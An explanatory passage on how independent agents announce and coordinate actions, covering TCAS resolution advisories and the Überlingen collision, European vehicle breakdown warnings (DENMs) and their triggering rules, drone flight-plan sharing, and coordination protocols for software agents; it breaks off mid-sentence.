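TCAS announces the manoeuvre it has advised, but on most airliners a pilot still has to carry it out. The main evidence on how often pilots do so comes from EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), which judged responses in the same radar recordings by two methods. By the method reported in the *ACAS Guide*, which allows for the time a descending aircraft needs before it can climb, pilots were correctly following 55 per cent of initial resolution advisories (RAs) after 8 seconds.

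Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* gives a lower figure for the same nine million flight hours, classifying 38 per cent of RAs as followed and 58 per cent as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. It also reports that the results improved markedly after 12 seconds. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent. Some of those crews may not have had time to change direction, but the aviation news site FlightGlobal reports that compliance with "climb" and "descend" instructions never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the instructions lasted.

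Pilots report better compliance than the radar studies show. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that about 11 per cent of RAs are not followed. The figures are not directly comparable, because the radar studies also count responses that were too weak or too strong, which pilots may not notice or report. In 45 per cent of the survey's cases of non-compliance, pilots had decided to rely on seeing or avoiding the other aircraft themselves. EUROCONTROL warns against this because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or at one that is about to carry out its own RA.

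Automation can help an aircraft's manoeuvre match its announcement more closely. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow an RA accurately, so the equipment that announces a climb also helps to perform it.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were on converging paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS version 7.0, and the two units coordinated correctly, issuing an RA to climb to the Tupolev and an RA to descend to the Boeing.

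The air traffic controller didn't know about either RA and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Under the TCAS protocol, the Tupolev's unit would have kept transmitting "do not pass above" throughout its resolution advisory (RA), although the aircraft was descending. The message correctly reflected the unit's advice but was misleading about where the aircraft was going.

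Version 7.0 of TCAS was designed to reverse both aircraft's directions if the original choice had clearly become wrong, in particular when one pilot did not follow an RA. At Überlingen, a reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and let the Tupolev continue descending. Chabert found that TCAS had worked as specified but had not issued a reversal, so the feature had failed in its purpose.

Several parts of the logic made a reversal unlikely in such cases:

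- Version 7.0 did not reverse an RA if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while converging, which is easily the case when both descend together.
- Each unit's calculation assumed that its own aircraft was following the RA, even when its altimeter showed otherwise.
- Only the aircraft with the lower Mode S address could start this kind of reversal. The same rule that settles ties so neatly could thus prevent the other aircraft from correcting a mistake.

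Engineers had already identified the weakness in early 2000 and drafted a change that same year. By mid-2002, they estimated that an aircraft would experience a late reversal, with the other aircraft manoeuvring against its RA, about once in every 213,000 flight hours in European airspace. Chabert lists four earlier incidents of the same type, in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany.

In the Japanese case, near Yaizu in January 2001, a controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew descended, and so did the crew of an approaching DC-10, as its own TCAS had instructed. Pilots who saw the other aircraft avoided a collision with late manoeuvres, which injured 100 of the 677 people on board the two jets. Both aircraft carried an older version of TCAS. When the Überlingen collision happened, Law was preparing an account of another controller instruction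 that contradicted an RA (*ACAS Bulletin 1*, 2002).

A better reversal rule would have dealt with only the last part of the problem. The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions, and the controller didn't know that his contradicted the RA. Pilots must now follow the RA over the controller's instruction unless that would endanger the aircraft. They report the RA by saying "TCAS RA", and the controller answers "Roger" and stops trying to change the aircraft's path. Pilots don't report whether they are climbing or descending, because TCAS may reverse the direction before the controller can use the information.

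### The repair in version 7.1

The change drafted in 2000 would have helped in only half of the cases, because it still let only the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal. Chabert describes a revised proposal in which the unit monitors whether its own aircraft is moving against its RA. The unit also checks whether the two aircraft are still heading for the same altitude, and if they are, the aircraft with the higher address can start the reversal too.

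Version 7.1 no longer gives an aircraft's announced intention priority over its observed movement. When it detects that one crew isn't following its RA, it reverses the instruction for the crew that is, and changes the other aircraft's instruction to match what that aircraft is already doing. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would hear "Climb, climb NOW" and the Tupolev's would hear "Maintain vertical speed, maintain".

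The unit waits at least 10 seconds after the first RA before reversing it, so that a slow pilot has time to respond, and it doesn't reverse in the last 4 seconds, when a new instruction would come too late. For the two airliners at 35,000 feet, that leaves 21 seconds in which it can reverse the RA.

In Chabert's simulations with one non-compliant pilot, the proposal lowered the risk ratio from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent in the ICAO model and from 19.0 to 16.8 per cent in the European one. Even with the proposal, the risk remains about seven times as high as when both pilots comply.

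Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old instruction meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some misunderstood it and did the opposite. One study found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. A fixed vocabulary that works between machines may still confuse the people who have to act on it.

The repair took a long time to reach aircraft. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe made it compulsory for airliners in December 2015, fifteen years after engineers had found the problem. In the first five years after Überlingen, the old logic failed to reverse in eight more cases in European airspace. The announcements work only if all aircraft use the same rules, which makes a bad rule slow to replace.

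### What ACAS X changes

ACAS X is a family of newer systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has funded since 2009. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives the same instructions as TCAS and coordinates with existing TCAS units, but chooses its advice differently. TCAS compares a few measurements with fixed thresholds. ACAS Xa estimates where both aircraft might be, allowing for measurement errors, and looks up the penalty for each possible action in a table that engineers calculated in advance. It then chooses the action with the lowest penalty, which may be to do nothing.

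ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 because it reduced near mid-air collisions by about 20 per cent in simulations. A European study found a risk ratio of 3.7 to 4.2 per cent for ACAS Xa, compared with 4.9 per cent for TCAS. In 12 million simulated flight hours, resolution advisories fell from 1,624 to 638. The greatest safety gain, about 47 per cent, came in encounters where one pilot didn't follow the advisory.

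Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS performed slightly better than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa also issued RAs in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. In the encounters where ACAS Xa issued no RA, the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from this.

Other members of the family are for aircraft without a pilot on board. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can order turns as well as climbs and descents, so its messages also indicate whether the drone will pass to the left or right. It coordinates only vertically with an airliner, because the airliner's equipment cannot order turns. An optional function flies the RA automatically, which removes the pilot's delay.

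The version for small drones, ACAS sXu, responds automatically by default, and under its performance standard the manoeuvre should begin within a second. But it doesn't coordinate with airliners. These drones carry no transponder, so TCAS can't detect them and they have to do all the avoiding. Coordination between small drones will need a direct radio link, which was not yet available when EUROCONTROL described the system in April 2025.

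## How cars broadcast their own breakdowns

TCAS coordinates two aircraft that have already detected each other. A car that breaks down has to warn drivers it has not detected, and in Europe equipped cars do this by broadcasting a warning message called a DENM. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (2016) distinguishes the DENM from the routine message that these cars send one to ten times a second, which gives their position, speed and heading. A car sends a DENM only when something noteworthy happens, and keeps sending it for as long as the event lasts.

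Each warning has a triggering condition, which specifies exactly what a car's sensors must detect before the car may send the warning. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and research organisations, writes these conditions. Its *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* presents them as the basis for trusting a message's content. A digital certificate can show that a genuine car sent the message, but not that the car has broken down.

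### When a car may send the warning

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Stationary Vehicle Warning* (2026), whose current version dates from July, sets four conditions for a breakdown message:

- The car is showing the driver a warning to stop because serious damage is immediate or imminent.
- The hazard lights are on.
- The car is stationary.
- A timer has run out.

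The timer starts at 30 seconds when the car stops. It loses 10 seconds for each of these signs that lasts at least 3 seconds: the automatic transmission is in park, the gearbox is in neutral, the parking brake is on, or someone has unfastened a seat belt. An open door, boot or bonnet cuts the timer to zero, as does switching off the ignition, again after 3 seconds. If the hazard lights go off or the car moves during the count, the car must abandon the detection.

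These signs assume a driver. An empty driverless car has nobody to unfasten a belt or open a door. Its computer could shift to park and apply the parking brake, but there would still be a 10-second wait. Read literally, the rules don't let such a car report a breakdown, because the warning has to be shown to a driver. The car would have to send the related "stopped vehicle" message, which uses the same timer but doesn't report a breakdown. A December 2025 revision made one allowance for automation by cutting the stopped-vehicle timer to zero when a safety function has just stopped the car because the driver is unresponsive.

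The dashboard warning is partly a forecast, since it can appear when damage is only imminent. But the car can't send that forecast to others as a breakdown message, because the message only describes a car that has already stopped. The falling voltage in the opening example would therefore not trigger it. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* lists a separate slow-vehicle warning, which might suit a failing car moving slowly towards the verge.

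### How long the warning lasts

Once the conditions hold, the car sends the message every second for 15 seconds. It then updates the values and repeats the new message in the same way. Each message is valid for 30 seconds, so a short gap in reception doesn't end the warning. If the driver switches off the ignition, the car immediately sends an update that is valid for 900 seconds, because it may not be able to send another.

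The warning area covers everything within 1,000 metres of the car. If a barrier separates the two directions of the road, the message applies only to traffic approaching from behind; otherwise it applies to both directions. The message also contains the car's position, heading and recent path, and how many minutes it has been stationary. It gives the lane only if a sensor such as a camera or radar has identified it, so receivers may not know whether the car is blocking a lane or standing on the hard shoulder.

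The car cancels the warning if it has been moving again for 5 seconds, if the hazard lights go off, or if it is more than 500 metres from where it stopped, for example on a tow truck. But a car with its ignition off doesn't have to keep its radio running to send the cancellation, so if a truck takes it away five minutes after the driver switched off the ignition, the warning can stay valid for another ten minutes.

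Each message also carries an information-quality grade. Grade 0 marks a sender that doesn't follow the triggering conditions. Grade 1 means only the basic conditions hold. Grade 2 means at least one of the 10-second signs is present, such as the parking brake. Grade 3 requires one of the signs that cut the timer to zero, such as an open door. The grade ranks the sender's evidence but isn't a probability, so receivers can't check its calibration as they could with a forecast of "70 per cent".

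### A breakdown beyond a bend

CARIAD's *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), a promotional page from Volkswagen's software company, also uses the example of a car that breaks down just after a sharp bend. It gives the radio range as up to 800 metres.

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 800 metres in about 22 seconds. Suppose it is that far behind another car when the other car stops. If the driver of the stopped car only switches on the hazard lights, the following car arrives 8 seconds before the stopped car sends its first message. If the driver also sets the parking brake immediately, the message goes out after 20 seconds, when the following car is 78 metres away. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the opening example, the following car needs 163 metres to stop.

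The main limit is how far the following car travels during the wait, plus the distance it needs to stop. Radio range matters less, because a car that is farther away receives the message later. The table shows how far away a car can be at the moment of the breakdown and still get the message too late. It assumes that the driver acts as soon as the car stops and that the radio link adds no delay.

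| What the driver of the stopped car does | Wait | Too late for cars within, at 80 km/h | Too late for cars within, at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on the hazard lights | 30 s | 740 m | 1,250 m |
| Also sets the parking brake | 20 s | 520 m | 890 m |
| Also shifts to park | 10 s | 300 m | 520 m |
| Switches on the hazard lights and opens a door | 3 s | 140 m | 270 m |

On the country road in the opening example, a car 800 metres back at 80 km/h would still have 133 metres left after the full 30 seconds, and it needs only 75. A car 500 metres back would reach the bend before it got any message.

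The 30-second wait matters less over a whole breakdown. If the car stands there for 20 minutes, the wait is 2.5 per cent of that time, and equipped cars that arrive after it can receive the message. But the first cars to arrive have the least other warning, because nobody has put out a triangle and no queue has formed.

### Early warnings and false ones

The timer makes sense as a filter because drivers also switch on their hazard lights when they stop to unload a parcel or let someone out. A car that broadcast each of these stops immediately would send many unnecessary warnings.

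Field data suggest that many ordinary stops still trigger warnings. *CAMASA* (Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues, 2026) reports on messages collected from production cars, mostly Volkswagens, driving through a test area in Modena, Italy. Roadside receivers recorded about 2.4 million DENMs. About 768,000 were stationary-vehicle warnings, and all of those used the generic code rather than the breakdown code. They came from 198 sender identities, but cars change identities for privacy, so there may have been fewer than 198 cars. Some may have had real trouble that the code didn't show, but deliveries are far more common than breakdowns on a city street.

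This is a reason to keep the timer for the stopped-vehicle message, where the hazard lights may be the only sign of a problem. It is a weaker reason to keep it for the breakdown message, because a car sending that message has already detected a serious fault. It could reasonably send a grade 1 message as soon as it stops and raise the grade when someone opens a door, which the grading system would allow but the timer doesn't.

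The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium does adjust its rules for other warnings. According to the change log in its *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Traffic Condition*, engineers improved the detection quality of traffic warnings in December 2022 and worked on the trigger rate of the warning for sudden drops in speed two years later.

Under the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Dangerous Situation* (2026), a car sends an emergency-brake message as soon as its systems request the emergency brake light. Manufacturers may instead have the car send it when it is travelling faster than 20 km/h and has been slowing by more than 7 metres per second squared for half a second. In that half second, a car behind at 130 km/h covers 18 metres. The braking car updates the message every 100 milliseconds while the condition holds. Each message is valid for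 2 seconds within 500 metres, and the car sends no cancellation because the message expires so quickly.

A false brake message does much less harm than a false breakdown message, because it disappears within 2 seconds instead of staying valid for up to 15 minutes. The car also measures its deceleration directly, but a warning that it will stay where it is depends on a guess about what the driver will do next. A crash that sets off the airbags removes most of that doubt, so the post-crash warning has no 30-second wait.

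### Whether the messages arrive

The radio link is fast. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025) summarises a trial on a 1.7-kilometre test track, where 90 to 98 per cent of safety messages arrived, with delays under 100 milliseconds. Most of the delay in a breakdown warning therefore comes from the triggering rules. The trial used controlled scenarios, and the reported runs with a roadworks warning were at only about 30 km/h.

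Copies of a breakdown warning tend to get lost together, because the same obstacle blocks one after another. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, three in a row will therefore tend to go missing more often than the once in a thousand times expected if losses were independent. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measured the links between a vehicle and roadside units in Modena. Delivery was close to 100 per cent along most of the route, with abrupt gaps where buildings blocked the signal.

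The usable range can also be much shorter than 800 metres. In a field test described in *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), a Volkswagen ID.4 about 220 metres from a roadside transmitter could not receive the transmitter's DENMs. When a robot 83 metres from the car relayed them, the car received them immediately. The test covered only one site, but a signal might need a similar relay at a bend with a hillside or a row of houses on the inside.

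*Evaluation and improvement of ETSI ITS Contention-Based Forwarding (CBF) of warning messages* (2024) describes how the European standards let vehicles relay a DENM, a type of hazard warning, through the whole warning area. The original message has high priority on the radio channel, but forwarded copies have the lowest, which puts them at a disadvantage when traffic is dense.

*LAST-V2X* (2026) simulated three cars in a line, with the lead car out of the third car's radio range and hidden from it by the second. When the lead car braked hard and the second relayed its emergency-brake message, the third gained 2.0 seconds of warning. At 80 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in that time. The relay works only if the middle car has the equipment.

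### Whether the messages prevent crashes

The most detailed evidence comes from simulations by engineers at Bosch, a supplier of braking systems. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) uses 925 reconstructed crashes from a German accident database, all of them at intersections where the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. The engineers replayed the crashes with three systems: full automatic braking triggered by the car's own sensors, gentler braking triggered by radio messages, and a combination of the two. Full braking reached 9 metres per second squared, and the gentler braking reached 4. Current radio messages don't meet the safety requirements for triggering a full emergency stop, because a false message could itself cause a crash.

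With one camera and one radar, sensor braking avoided 36.4 per cent of the crashes. The other systems' results depended on how early message-triggered braking could begin before the predicted crash.

| Earliest braking on messages | Messages alone | Messages and sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before the crash | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| 1.5 seconds | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| 1.25 seconds | 41.0% | 75.5% |

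These percentages all come from simulations, and they overstate the value of sending messages. Sensor braking could begin no earlier than 1.25 seconds before the crash. When the message system had the same limit, its advantage shrank to less than 5 percentage points. Late detection, the problem that radio solves, explained only 12.6 per cent of the crashes with sensor braking. Slippery roads and a rule that delayed braking while the driver could still swerve explained more. When Zimmermann and colleagues gave the sensor system the correct road friction and removed that rule, it avoided 62.3 per cent of crashes without any messages.

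The simulation also gave every vehicle a radio and assumed that no message got lost within 56 metres. That range came from earlier research on how far messages travel reliably at intersections. If a bend cut the range of a breakdown warning to 56 metres, a car at 80 km/h would receive it too late to stop. The simulated cars relied on routine position messages, so the study did not test DENMs.

CARIAD nevertheless cites this study for its headline of 45,000 fewer crashes, which the study does not really support. Germany had about 45,000 rear-end collisions with injuries in 2024, and CARIAD says that partial braking in response to radio messages could prevent 80 per cent of them. Even if that were right, there would be 36,000 fewer crashes. More importantly, Zimmermann and colleagues simulated no rear-end collisions, and partial braking on messages alone never got above 74.4 per cent.

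*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, a 2025 study by Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues at a Spanish university and Toyota, is closer to the purpose of a DENM. It simulated a car braking suddenly in motorway traffic moving at 130 km/h, with human drivers controlling all the cars. The simulation assumed that drivers took 2.5 seconds to respond without a warning system and 0.75 seconds with an alert from sensors or radio, plus a short delay for detection or transmission. This assumption accounts for much of the benefit, because a car at that speed travels 63 metres in the 1.75 seconds saved. A driver who looks at the dashboard first, or distrusts the warning, would gain less.

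The radio message helps most when several cars follow one another. A sensor detects only the car directly in front, so each driver's delay adds to the next one's. With a radio, a driver can receive the alert from a car two or more places ahead and brake before the car directly in front does.

None of these simulations included a broken-down car, and none of the field trials measured whether drivers braked sooner or had fewer crashes. Iandolo and colleagues recorded real traffic but counted only messages and movements. Comparing crash rates between similar cars with the system switched on and off would provide much better evidence. This should be possible with millions of cars already built, but it might take years because breakdown collisions are rare.

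### How many cars can send and receive them

CARIAD reports that Volkswagen has produced 2.3 million cars across Europe with the technology, which it calls Car2X. The system is standard in the ID.7 and optional in models such as the Golf, Tiguan and ID.4. This figure overstates the number in use, because the driver has to activate the system in the car's menu.

The benefit of radio warnings depends more strongly on the share of cars equipped than it does for most safety equipment. A camera helps its owner whatever the car in front carries, but a radio warning needs equipment in both cars. If 20 per cent of cars have it and they mix evenly in traffic, both cars in a random pair have it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If 50 per cent of cars have it, that rises to 25 per cent.

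Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. Radio prevented fewer collisions than sensors when less than about 20 per cent of cars had the equipment, and more when the share was higher. To halve collisions, about 66 per cent of cars needed sensors, 55 per cent needed radios, or 45 per cent needed both.

Europe is far below these shares. The EU has roughly 250 million cars, so even if all 2.3 million cars with the system were on its roads and had it switched on, they would make up less than 1 per cent. Only about one random pair of cars in 12,000 could exchange a warning.

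Roadside equipment can help at this stage because only the receiving car then needs a radio. Volkswagen says that the German motorway operator has fitted over 1,000 roadworks trailers with transmitters and that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. Breakdown services also use the system, so a recovery vehicle can warn traffic about a stranded car that has no radio. But it can only do so once it arrives, when the riskiest minutes may already be over.

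### What Euro NCAP rewards

A legal requirement would raise the share faster, but a US proposal to put such radios in all new cars failed. In Europe, some of the pressure comes from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) now awards points to cars that send and receive warnings about local hazards, including breakdowns.

The reward for breakdown warnings is small. A car can earn 0.15 points for sending them, or 0.2 if it uses both direct radio and a cloud service, and another 0.15 for receiving them and informing the driver. Warnings for all local hazards together can earn at most 3 points. Dhaka (2025), in *Euro NCAP announces 2026 protocol, introduces major updates*, reports that the rating has four parts with 100 points each, so local hazard warnings make up at most 3 per cent of one part.

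A car earns points for sending only if it gathers the data itself. Reports that a driver enters by hand don't count, which fits the consortium's reliance on sensor data. But manufacturers mostly declare their own compliance, and the protocol requires only that the car inform the driver "in due time", without specifying a number of seconds. A car could therefore earn the points for breakdown warnings even if it had sent nothing by the time the first car came round the bend.

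The protocol also gives little extra credit for direct radio. A manufacturer that uses only the mobile network and a shared cloud service can earn up to 2.5 of the 3 points, and adding direct radio adds at most half a point. Euro NCAP (2025) recommends combining the two. The cloud route reaches cars without a special radio and isn't limited to a few hundred metres, but it can be slower. In a study on a Slovenian motorway, described in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Continuous App-Based Traffic Alerts Reduced Uninformed Drivers by 79.45 Percent* (2026), a phone app sent alerts 18 seconds after an incident was detected when the process was automatic, and 27 seconds after when an operator had to start it. At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in 18 seconds.

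## The view that agents should report to a coordinator

Agents that receive a breakdown warning each work out their own response, and two sensible responses can clash. Suppose a delivery drone broadcasts that it is losing power and coming down. Two drones below it, neither knowing what the other will do, both head for the only empty gap nearby. If they then announce their moves to each other, they still have to settle which one goes elsewhere while the first drone is falling.

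The case for a coordinator is that one party can see all the plans and arrange the responses together. It can send one drone into the gap and the other around it, give priority to a drone carrying blood to a hospital, and order a third to stay on the ground. Peers could exchange the same facts and still lack the authority to do this, especially if they belong to different companies. A coordinator also reduces the number of connections needed. A hundred agents need 4,950 links to warn each other directly (100 × 99 / 2), but only 100 to reach a coordinator. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, as naming a safety lead made teams of language-model agents act more safely.

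### How drones file their plans

F3548, an ASTM International standard, sets out how drone operators can share their flight plans. Before a flight, a company called a service supplier files an "operational intent" for the operator. This describes the flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with boundaries, a floor, a ceiling, and a start and end time. A drone crossing a town might reserve one block from 10:00 to 10:04 and the next from 10:03 to 10:07.

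Each supplier holds its own plans. A shared index records which supplier has a plan in which area, and the suppliers get the details from one another. To file a plan, a supplier must show that it has the current version of every plan nearby. If one of them has changed, the index rejects the filing and the supplier has to check again. A supplier may plan a higher-priority flight through the airspace of a lower-priority one, and the regulator decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. The coordinator here is a set of shared rules and services that can refuse a plan but can't steer a drone.

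Until it ends, a plan is in one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has filed the plan, but the drone isn't using it yet |
| Activated | The drone is flying the plan |
| Nonconforming | The drone has left its reserved airspace or time window, but should be able to return |
| Contingent | The drone can't return to the plan, for example because it has to land early |

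A nonconforming plan can become active again, while a contingent plan can only end.

If a gust pushes a drone out of its block, its supplier changes the state of the drone's plan to nonconforming and adds the airspace where the drone may now go. The supplier doesn't have to prove that this airspace is free, because a drone that is already off course can't wait for permission. The index returns a list of suppliers subscribed to updates about the area. The drone's supplier sends them the new details, and they can warn their own operators. These suppliers can also ask for the drone's position while it is off its plan.

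This warning goes only to suppliers with an interest in the area, whereas a DENM goes to every equipped car in range. The warning is also delayed because it passes through two companies before it reaches another operator. If that took 5 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres in the meantime. Filed plans are therefore good for keeping flights apart in advance and for rerouting distant traffic, but drones that are already close need a direct method such as ACAS sXu.

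### Aircraft outside the coordinator's reach

The United States does not yet have a final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, Part 108, in August 2025, along with Part 146, a companion rule for service suppliers. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the agency missed its deadline of 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had received the final rule on 10 July and still had it on the morning of 8 December.

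Under the proposed Part 108 rule, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, instead wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries.

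A coordinator can arrange only the traffic it knows about, so pilots or drones must prevent collisions involving the rest. The FAA's proposal gives much of this responsibility to pilots, who may struggle to see a small drone in time. Under AOPA's alternative, drones would be responsible and would need their own sensors as well as a filed plan.

### Whether controllers should see resolution advisories

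An air traffic controller is a coordinator with full authority to give orders, but the controller at Überlingen didn't know that his order contradicted a resolution advisory (RA). The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, responded in *ACAS Improvements* (2003) by asking that controllers be able to see which aircraft have an RA. Aircraft already transmit this information to the ground, so the debate is about whether to put it on the controller's screen.

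Pilots' voice reports often come late, and some never come. Belgocontrol's *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by the Belgian air traffic control provider, says that controllers of cruising traffic learn of an RA by voice an average of 29 seconds after it begins. An automatic display would show it within 8.9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. The two airliners in the earlier example get their RAs about 35 seconds before their closest approach, so the display would leave the controller about 26 seconds, compared with 6 after a voice report. According to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, pilots report only 48 per cent of "climb" and "descend" RAs.

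The extra time is meant to let the controller hold back an instruction that might contradict the RA, because TCAS is already solving the conflict. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes one test of such a display, with 12 controllers from four European centres. SKYbrary reports that controllers in this series of simulations had better awareness and gave fewer instructions to aircraft that were responding to an RA. They did not focus on the RA at the expense of other traffic.

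Nobody has measured how much safety this would add. A later trial, summarised in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), confirmed that the display was feasible but reached no firm conclusion on safety or the best procedure. The trial could not reproduce authentic resolution advisories, so it produced no quantitative results.

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposes the display. When a pilot says "TCAS RA", the controller knows that the crew is following the RA and leaving its assigned path, which a symbol on a screen doesn't confirm. The objection is serious because crews are often slow to follow an RA or don't follow it at all. A controller who sees "climb" and moves other traffic out of the way may be making room above an aircraft that is descending.

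Practice varies. In 2017, Belgocontrol reported that the UK regulator did not allow the display, partly because it also showed RAs that require no change of path. Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff had installed it and then switched it off. The Czech provider showed the direction of the RA in under 2 seconds and trained controllers not to contradict it, but controllers remained responsible for keeping the aircraft apart until the pilot reported the RA. Belgocontrol recommended a similar approach, with the display for information only and its sound alert off. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it leaves controllers responsible for two aircraft at a time when they should avoid some of their usual instructions.

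### What a lead agent learns from task states

For software agents, the best-known reporting format is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced. One agent gives another a task, and the task then has a state that the first agent can check or receive updates about:

- **Still open:** submitted, working, input required (the agent needs an answer) or authorisation required (it needs permission or a login).
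- **Finished:** completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

The lead agent can ask to cancel a task, but the other agent may be unable to stop it.

An agent reports "failed" only after it has failed. An agent that thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of failing within a minute still reports "working". It can attach a note, but the list has no state between working normally and having failed. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will report "completed".

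Task states also don't show whether two tasks conflict. Each lead agent tracks the tasks it has assigned, and two tasks can both be marked "working" while one undoes the other.

### One agent deletes a machine while another rebuilds it

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a virtual machine, a software-based computer that a customer rents from a cloud provider. Agent A wants to delete the machine permanently, and Agent B wants to delete it and build a replacement.

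- **B deletes the machine first.** A's request fails because the machine is gone. B builds the new machine, A tries again, and this time A deletes B's replacement.
- **A deletes the machine first.** B's request fails because the machine is gone. B then builds the new one, which undoes A's decision.

Whether a machine exists at the end depends only on timing. The agents can tell from the provider's error message that a request failed, but not that another agent wants the opposite result, so they keep trying.

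Announcing intentions would help only if the agents announced the results they want. A and B are both about to delete the machine, so if each broadcast only its next step, the messages would be identical and the agents would appear to agree. If A said it wants no machine and B said it wants a new one, they would know about the conflict, but they would still need a way to settle it.

Li and colleagues are developing CloudWeaver, a layer between the agents and the cloud provider. It keeps a map of resources and pending changes, checks each request against that map, and locks whatever the request will change. If agent B's request comes first, CloudWeaver can delay or refuse agent A's and tell A what B is trying to do. A can then change its plan instead of retrying blindly.

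Queuing doesn't solve this case, because if A's deletion waits for B to finish, it will destroy the new machine. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should exist, and CloudWeaver's locks don't settle that. A coordinator therefore needs a ranking of goals as well as a complete view of them.

The reported test used six operations from three sessions on Microsoft's Azure cloud, not this example. Run one at a time, all six succeeded in 33.03 seconds. Running them as soon as possible took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one of two simultaneous changes to the same network. With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded in 25.55 seconds. The fast run did not retry its rejected operation, so the test doesn't show whether coordination is quicker than retrying.

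### Asking before acting

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for agents with different owners, where no lead agent has authority over everyone. Three of its layers handle the actual work:

- **Intent:** Before acting, an agent announces its goal, the files or other resources it will touch, a priority and an expiry time. The coordinator looks for overlaps with other active intentions.
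- **Operation:** The agent submits its change with a digital fingerprint of the file it started from. If someone else has changed the file since then, the fingerprints don't match and the coordinator rejects the change.
- **Conflict:** The coordinator reports an overlap to the agents involved, which can accept or dispute it. A dispute can go to an arbiter, such as a person. If nobody resolves it in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources.

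In one demonstration, one agent planned to fix a security bug in two files while another planned to reorganise the same two files and a third. The coordinator flagged the overlap, and when asked separately, both agents said the security fix should go first. The second agent's first attempt still used the old versions of the files, so the coordinator rejected it and the agent redid the work on the new versions.

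The coordinator also watches for crashed agents. If an agent's heartbeat stops, the coordinator suspends that agent's intentions, and another agent can ask to take over. This handles sudden losses like the crash of Tambe's scout, but not gray failures, which don't interrupt the heartbeat.

Qian and colleagues report that three agents reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds without it. Most of that gain probably comes from working in parallel, because in the slower run the agents worked one after another, with a person passing messages between them. They spent 63 seconds of that run waiting for the language model's answers, a wait that would drop to about 21 seconds if all three worked at the same time. The benchmark doesn't include agents working in parallel without a coordinator, which would be the fair comparison. It was also a single run and didn't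 measure the quality of the reviews.

Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, proposes a stricter system for coding agents. Each agent lists the edits it will make, called "committed", and those it might turn out to need, called "contingent". (A contingent edit is only a possible one, unlike a contingent drone flight, which has already gone wrong.) Only committed edits reserve part of the code. The system admits a new plan I alongside the set Γ of active plans under this rule:

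**Admit(I | Γ) ⇔ SafePair(I, J) for every J in Γ, and no circular dependencies**

- SafePair(I, J) means that plans I and J have no unresolved conflict. They may touch different things, or they may have an arrangement that makes the overlap safe, such as editing separate parts of a file.
- A circular dependency would exist if, for example, I needed the result of J and J needed the result of I.

Suppose one agent is editing lines 1 to 50 of a file. The system can admit a second agent that will edit lines 100 to 150, but an agent that would rewrite the whole file has to wait or change its plan. When an agent reaches a contingent edit, the system applies the rule again before allowing it. The system blocks any edit that the agent didn't list.

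Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of programming tasks:

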